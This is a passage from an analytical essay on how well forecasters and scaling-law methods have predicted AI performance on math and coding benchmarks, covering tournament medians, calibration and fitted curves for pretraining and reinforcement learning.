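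Mayland based the high figure for 2030 mainly on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Hassabis was nearly right about the timing, but the solution came from OpenAI, which published it about 20 months after his remark. Mayland had to decide beforehand whether the remark was hype, and it would be easy to find similar remarks that proved wrong.

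A stricter Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires an AI system to work independently and also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The 17 people who had answered it gave a median forecast of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030.

Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026 have the advantage of covering several fields. In January she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. In mathematics, the easier task was to solve the hardest problem at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, and the harder one was to write a paper that a top journal or conference would publish.

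In August she reviewed her forecasts in Planned Obsolescence (2026). Several systems had solved the olympiad problem. AI agents had also found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but other people told her that the agents could not explain such results well enough to write the paper. She thought AI had beaten the prediction in spirit. In her view, AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics, a bit ahead in games, and roughly on track in video and logistics. It had not organized a wedding for 100 guests, and nobody had documented it planning a child's birthday party, which was one of her 80% tasks.

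If her probabilities were well calibrated, AI would complete about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones by December. By August, it had completed two, probably three, of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones. Those counts fit her probabilities well, but she may still have been too cautious, since more than four months were left. The olympiad result is little evidence that she underestimated progress, because she had thought it likely. The main evidence that she underestimated progress in mathematics is therefore one ambiguous 20% prediction, which she scored herself with help from two AI models.

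LEAP's software forecasts look more clearly too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. But that was only 5 of 15 problems. A commenter pointed out that earlier models had solved one problem each and three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no earlier model had.

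In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by December, measured by how long they take a human expert. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, up from 1.5 at the time. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters, previously the more pessimistic group, expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

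### Better forecasters or easier questions

Forecasts for MATH improved after 2022, perhaps because forecasters learned from the earlier failure, or perhaps because the question became easier once a large company had made a serious attempt and published a detailed account of what worked. Comparing errors in points can mislead, because a median forecast of 74% can be at most 26 points too low, while a median of 12.7% can be up to 87 points too low. A fairer measure is the actual odds of a correct answer divided by the forecast odds, so 1 is a perfect forecast and anything above 1 is an underestimate.

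| Forecast | Median | Result | Actual odds divided by forecast odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind in 2021, MATH in 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.0 |
| Hypermind in 2022, MATH in 2023 | 64.1% | 69.6% | 1.3 |
| Hypermind in 2021, MMLU in 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 1.6 |
| Hypermind in 2022, MMLU in 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | 2.4 |
| Steinhardt in 2022, MATH in 2023 | 73% | 69.6% | 0.8 |
| Metaculus in 2022, MATH in 2025 | 88% | at least 94.8% | at least 2.5 |
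| AI Digest survey, FrontierMath in 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| AI Digest survey, Cybench in 2025 | 62% | 82% | 2.8 |

The improvement on MATH remains after this correction. But Hypermind's forecasters did worse on MMLU in their second attempt than in their first, and the result was again far outside their distribution. Steinhardt had pointed out in July that combining the strengths of two published models, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla, would give about 74.2%, already above the forecasters' median. If the forecasters had become better at forecasting AI in general, their errors on both MATH and MMLU should have shrunk. Their record better fits the second explanation, that MATH had become easier to forecast.

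Steinhardt and the Metaculus community did well on both benchmarks, with medians of about 82% for MMLU, so skill probably mattered too. Neither had entered the same contest in 2021, so it is impossible to say how much they had improved. The forecasts were also not independent. Steinhardt adjusted his toward Metaculus, and some of the tournament's participants had read his blog, so the three close medians for the same MATH score should count as closer to one success than to three.

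Forecasters also choose whether to take part. About half of the experts who joined the persuasion tournament dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, and only five AI experts answered one of its questions about AGI. Those who stayed may have been unusually interested in forecasting or confident in their views, so their results can't establish how well a typical researcher would do.

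The most accurate of these forecasts were made no more than a year ahead. The July 2022 Metaculus median for 2025 was too low by a factor of at least 2.5 in odds, assuming that the 94.8% from Barnett's question would count under the same rules, while the same community's forecast for 2023 was slightly too high. The olympiad forecasts, made almost three years ahead, were worse still. Prieto, however, found no strong evidence that the Metaculus tournament's forecasts were less accurate about two years ahead than less than a year ahead. The longer-range misses on mathematics come from only a few questions, all of which depended on the same rapid improvement in language models.

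## Predicting reasoning scores from smaller models

A model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls along a smooth curve as training uses more computation. Scores on GSM8K and MATH are much harder to extrapolate, partly because errors compound from step to step, as they probably did in GPT-2's written solutions. If a model has probability $p$ of getting each step right, independently of the others, it gets a five-step solution right with probability $p^5$.

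| Success per step, $p$ | Five-step problems solved | Ten-step problems solved | $-\ln(p^5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 3% | 1.78 |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.53 |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 0.10 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 70% to 90% adds 42 points to the five-step score, and raising it to 98% adds another 31. Researchers who had only tested models below 50% per step would have seen five-step scores of about 3% or less, with almost no trend to extend, even if the models were steadily getting better at single steps.

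The last column is easier to work with because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, giving $-\ln(p^5) = 5 \times (-\ln p)$. If $-\ln p$ falls by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in computation, the value for the whole problem falls by the same factor. Two sets of formulas from 2025 predict this logarithm instead of the score.

### From loss to correct answers

Before GSM8K or MATH existed, Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, tried to predict how larger successors to GPT-3 would score on the tasks in the GPT-3 paper. Finnveden used a known scaling law to predict a larger model's loss, then converted that loss into a score using a curve fitted to results from eight sizes of GPT-3.

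Finnveden avoided plotting scores against parameter count because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens. This was more text than was efficient for the small models and made them unusually good for their size, so a trend line based on size would understate the gains from larger models trained efficiently. A year later, the MATH and GSM8K papers plotted trend lines against size.

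Most task categories improved fairly steadily. Arithmetic scores, however, stayed flat for the smaller models and then rose very fast, and Finnveden left them out of the separate straight-line projections. Finnveden estimated that near-perfect scores on the whole set would require at least three orders of magnitude more computation, but did not rule out "sudden, surprising algorithmic progress".

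Scores are hard to predict partly because probabilities have to be converted to right and wrong answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this conversion step by step on multiple-choice tests, using five families of models. At each step, they measured how closely the result for each question correlated with training computation. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the probability of the correct choice had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed choices added up to 100%, that share fell to 40%. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

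The wrong choices make scores hard to predict, because a forecaster has to know how their probabilities change as well as how the probability of the correct choice changes. Suppose one model gives the correct choice a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong choice 1%, and a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model gives the correct choice twice the probability but picks the wrong one. Schaeffer and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, but something similar can happen in Dean's toy-shop problem, where a model has to give the correct answer, 21, a higher probability than 11.

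All-or-nothing grading can't fully explain sudden jumps in ability, although some researchers have argued that the jumps are mostly artifacts of it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) graded models by the probability they gave to the correct answer on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Performance still stayed flat before it started to rise.

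### Formulas for GSM8K and MATH

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, also led by Schaeffer, tests three formulas. They predict $P_k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct:

$$-\ln P_k = E_0 + \frac{C_0}{C^{\alpha}}, \qquad -\ln P_k = E_1 + \frac{N_0}{N^{\beta}} + \frac{D_0}{D^{\gamma}}, \qquad -\ln P_k = E_2 + K_0\,(-\ln G)^{\kappa}.$$

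Here $C$ is the training computation, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $G$ the average probability that the model assigns to the benchmark's reference solutions. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each $k$. When $k$ is above 1, the measure is more lenient than majority voting, because the model gets credit for a correct attempt even if nobody could have identified it as correct.

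The first formula follows from the second if developers divide their computation well between model size and training text. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must train on less text. The best division gives a curve with the shape of the first formula, where $1/\alpha = 1/\beta + 1/\gamma$. A model that is too large for its training text performs worse than that curve predicts, which is another reason to distrust extrapolations from size alone.

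The data come from Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers had released copies of each model from different stages of training, and the researchers tested these on 128 problems from each benchmark. They then hid the results of the models trained with more computation and tried to predict the result of the one trained with the most. For $k = 1$ and $k = 100$ on GSM8K, the computation formula became reliable once the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's computation, and its error settled at around 10%.

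That 10% error is in $-\ln P_k$, so its size in percentage points depends on the score. If the true score is 2%, the forecast could fall between about 1.4% and 3.0%. If it is 50%, the forecast could fall between about 47% and 54%. With 10,000 attempts, the relative errors were larger and the fit needed models within a factor of about 30. Relative error is less informative in that case, because $-\ln P_k$ is close to zero when a model solves nearly every problem at least once.

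All three formulas predicted about equally well. The constants in the third were the most stable on GSM8K, where models using 100,000 times less compute than the target gave nearly the final values. On MATH, the constants settled only when the models were within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. The third formula also requires $G$ for the larger model, so a forecaster would have to train that model first or predict $G$ separately.

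The fitted limits give reason to doubt these curves when they are extended very far. For a single attempt on GSM8K, $E_0$ is about 2, which implies that accuracy would level off at $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, however much computation went into training. The second formula's limit of 3.87 implies a ceiling of 2%. Neither ceiling can be a property of GSM8K, since Gemma 3 scored 89.2% with about 4 billion parameters. They may reflect Pythia's training text and how the researchers sampled its answers, or the scores may be too low to show where the ceiling is.

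Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used a simpler formula with no such limit. If $Q$ is the score,

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

The Apple team ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For this formula, they always used 20 training tokens per parameter. They fitted the two constants to the runs that used less computation, then predicted the scores of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much. On GSM8K, the predictions were off by an average of 5.6 points, or 9.7% of the score. Those two figures suggest the held-out scores averaged around 58%, so a typical forecast would have been about 52% or 64%.

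An error of that size is small enough to be useful, but GSM8K had the largest error in points of the 12 benchmarks, whose errors averaged 2.0 points. A more flexible curve with a bend in it did worse on GSM8K, missing by 8.1 points. Krajewski and colleagues also compared their direct method with two-stage methods like Finnveden's, which first predict the probability of the correct answer and then use it to predict the score. The direct method's relative error averaged 2.0% across benchmarks, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-stage method. Errors compound in the two-stage method because a small mistake in the predicted probability becomes a larger one in the score.

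The forecast depends heavily on the training text. In the main experiments, 10% of the text came from a collection of mathematical reasoning. When the team trained similar models only on C4, a collection of general web pages, scores on math and code stayed at chance level. The formula still worked well for other tasks, but the math scores showed no trend to extrapolate. A formula fitted to the C4 models could not have predicted the effect of changing the text, just as PaLM's scores on MATH gave little indication of Minerva's.

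### Models that still score near zero

Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores are noisy. Their method therefore doesn't work for a benchmark that every existing model fails. Snell and colleagues tried to address this by fine-tuning small models. A model that fails with a few examples in its prompt may succeed after training on several thousand, and they used the fine-tuned results to predict when larger models would succeed with the prompt alone.

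They described performance as a flat line that starts rising at some loss $E$:

$$\text{score} = A \max(E - L, 0) + B,$$

where $L$ is the model's loss, $B$ is the score from guessing and $A$ is the slope. Always giving the most common answer in the GSM8K training set, for example, scores 2.6%. Fine-tuning moves the turning point $E$ toward weaker models, and more examples move it further. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, saved at different stages of its training, on different amounts of data $D$. They fitted

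$$E(D) = k(\ln D)^{a} + c$$

and then reduced $D$ to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The models with 7 and 13 billion parameters showed whether the predicted turning point was right.

The prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true point on all four tasks tested (nats are units of loss based on natural logarithms). The researchers then removed the stronger copies to see how early the prediction would have worked. On GSM8K, it succeeded with 3.9 times less computation than the first successful model needed, and on MMLU with 4.3 times less. The factors were only about 2 on the other two tasks. The GSM8K result is a little fragile because one prediction failed between two that succeeded.

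A tolerance of 0.1 nats can be wide for large models. Snell and colleagues also predicted that Llama 2 would start to succeed on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter version. They estimated that this would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has trained that model, so the prediction remains untested. The method also predicts only where scores begin to rise, not how high they will go.

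Cobbe and colleagues had published similar evidence in October 2021. Their fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 20.6% on GSM8K, far more than models of that size scored when only prompted. Under the 2024 method, this result gave reason to expect that larger models would solve such problems with only a few worked examples. But forecasters could not have worked out the date or the score from one fine-tuned model, and nobody had yet shown that the shift was regular enough to forecast from.

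### Predicting gains from known prompting methods

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) asked whether results from weaker models could be used to predict how much chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting would help stronger ones. They used 77 existing models from many developers instead of training their own. These models differ too much in efficiency to plot together against training computation, so the researchers looked for a common scale in the models' scores on standard benchmarks.

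Three combined scores captured about 97% of the variation across the benchmarks. The first is roughly a measure of general ability, the second leans toward mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming. If $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are a model's values on these scales, its predicted score on a new task is

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_1 S_1 + b_2 S_2 + b_3 S_3 + a)}}.$$

For GSM8K, they fitted this curve three times, using prompts with final answers only, prompts with eight worked examples, and worked examples with a vote among five samples. They left GSM8K out of the benchmarks used to build the three scales, because including it would have made the task trivial. They fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B and tested it on 30 stronger ones. One of these, Llama 2 70B, took about ten times as much computation as the cutoff.

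The curves accurately predicted the stronger models' scores under all three methods, and did so better than curves based on model size or training computation. The gain from worked examples grew much more with general ability than the gain from voting did. Knowledge and programming skill mattered more for the score with worked examples than for the score without them. Microsoft's Phi models, trained largely on synthetic text, began to benefit earlier than other families but then improved more slowly.

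The researchers also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up on the four tasks they highlighted, all of which earlier work had described as improving suddenly. This is stronger evidence than a test on models that already existed, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit the new scores.

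But predicting how Llama 3.1 will do with worked examples requires its scores on the other benchmarks. For a model that nobody has trained yet, those scores would have to be forecast too. This is possible, because Ruan and colleagues found that within one family the scales rise steadily with the logarithm of computation, but it adds another source of error. Leaked test questions would also distort the scales, and the method doesn't account for them.

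### Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

Many current models have a further training stage, reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and are rewarded for correct answers. This makes solutions like the rewarded ones more likely. Pre-training curves do not cover this stage, and developers have very quickly increased the computation they use for it.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems that a model solves during such training:

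$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

The score starts at $R_0$ and approaches a ceiling $A$. The model makes half of its total gain by computation $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ controls how quickly the rest follows. With $B = 2$, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

The researchers fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for an 8-billion-parameter model (a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip). When they continued training to 100,000 GPU-hours, the scores closely followed the prediction. Scores for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, also followed its curve when they extended training from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 2 points of each other.

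Those results apply to a fixed model, set of training problems and recipe. Changing one detail can move the ceiling by more than the margin of error. In the team's basic recipe, computing the network's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The same correction made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the recipe had improved. Allowing the model to write longer solutions slowed its early progress but raised the final score, so a comparison of short runs could have favored the wrong setting.

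The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) studied model size, data and computation together in mathematical reasoning, but also tested on problems of the kind used in training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made both observations and tested on separate benchmarks in mathematics, coding and planning.

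Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, in two separate runs, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics and code. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. An S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of computation both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with code leveled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. A good early fit was therefore not enough to determine which curve to extend, and the same problem made the 2021 estimate for MATH so uncertain.

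Predictions for the mathematics benchmarks were reliable over this range. Predictions for coding and planning were much less reliable, and single benchmarks were noisier than their average. In the chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the level a model could reach through reinforcement learning depended partly on its pre-training, which is a reason not to apply one base model's curve to another.

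### How far ahead the tests reach

The successful tests cover fairly short distances, and each one keeps most of the conditions the same.

| Source | What it predicts | Distance beyond the fitted models | Error | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | Where GSM8K scores start to rise | 3.9 times the computation | Under 0.1 nats | Model family, prompt |
| *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* | GSM8K success in 1 or 100 attempts | About 100 times | About 10% of $-\ln P_k$ | Model family, prompt, sampling |
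| Krajewski and colleagues | GSM8K score | Up to 6.7 times | 5.6 points | Training text and recipe, prompt |
| Khatri and colleagues | Success on problems like the training ones | 2 to 2.8 times | Close match | Base model, problems, recipe |
| Cheng and colleagues | Mathematics, coding and planning benchmarks | Nearly 2 times | Reliable only on mathematics | Base model, problems, recipe |

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extrapolated further than any other successful forecast these papers mention. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the company used models trained with 1,000 times less computation to predict the average logarithm of GPT-4's success rate on a set of coding problems. Success on individual problems sometimes fell as models grew, even though the average improved smoothly.

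A short range would not have been the main obstacle in 2021. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so PaLM took about

$$\frac{540 \times 780}{175 \times 300} \approx 8$$

times as much as GPT-3, and Minerva's extra training used only about 3% as many tokens as PaLM's. Several of the methods above have worked over a distance of this kind. But a curve fitted to GPT-3's scores on MATH would still have missed Minerva's 50.3%, because none of the fitted points would have included mathematical web pages, worked examples or voting.

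### Forecasting a method before anyone has tried it

The GSM8K scores that Wei and colleagues published for PaLM show the difference between a tried method and an untried one. The table shows predictions for the version with 540 billion parameters, made using only the scores of the versions with 8 and 62 billion. For each of the two prompts, it gives the predictions from three kinds of curve drawn through those two scores.

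| Curve through the two smaller models | Final answers only | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 14.6% | 57.2% |
| Power law for $-\ln Q$ | 16.6% | 64.9% |
| Logistic curve | 18.6% | 82.9% |
| Actual score at 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

When the prompt shows only final answers, all three curves come within about 3 points of the model's score, but they are roughly 40 points below what the same model scored with worked examples. The forecaster could have fitted the right curve to accurate data and still have badly underestimated what the model could do.

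Every curve fitted to the smaller models' scores with worked examples in the prompt predicts a large gain. The straight line's prediction is nearly perfect, but this is luck, since two data points are too few to determine which curve is right. The logistic curve's prediction is 26 points too high, which is still a smaller error than that of a forecast made without trying the prompt. Testing only the smallest model would have been misleading, because worked examples slightly lowered its score.

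Ruan and colleagues' success depends on the same condition. They could predict the gain from chain-of-thought prompting because they had measured it on dozens of weaker models, two years after the method became well known. Nobody could have estimated those constants from 2021 scores, because nobody had tested the method yet. A forecaster who uses these formulas still has to allow some probability for a new method, because the fitted error margins do not account for one.

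The same problem affects judging an existing model. A score depends on the prompt, the output limit and the number of attempts as well as on the model. GPT-3 scored 5.2% on MATH in a test that left no room for working, so the result was weak evidence of what it could do under better conditions. Testing each known method and fitting a separate curve to each removes part of this uncertainty. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples is another check. If it raises the score sharply, larger models may soon reach similar scores with an ordinary prompt, although Snell and colleagues could not tell whether fine-tuning reveals an existing ability or speeds up the learning of a new one.

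Even the ranking of two models can depend on the number of attempts. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model solved more problems from the 2024 AIME on a single try than the original model did. But with 1,024 tries per problem, the original solved more of them at least once. On BoxNet, a planning task, the trained model scored higher with both one try (9.9%, up from 3.8%) and 1,024 tries (51%, up from 34%).

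Cheng and colleagues also looked for new approaches in the trained model's solutions. They compared 16 solutions per question from before and after training, and found that 12.7% of the later ones used an approach missing from the earlier 16. That could mean the training taught the model something new, but 16 samples are too few to tell. An approach the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 samples in about 44% of cases.
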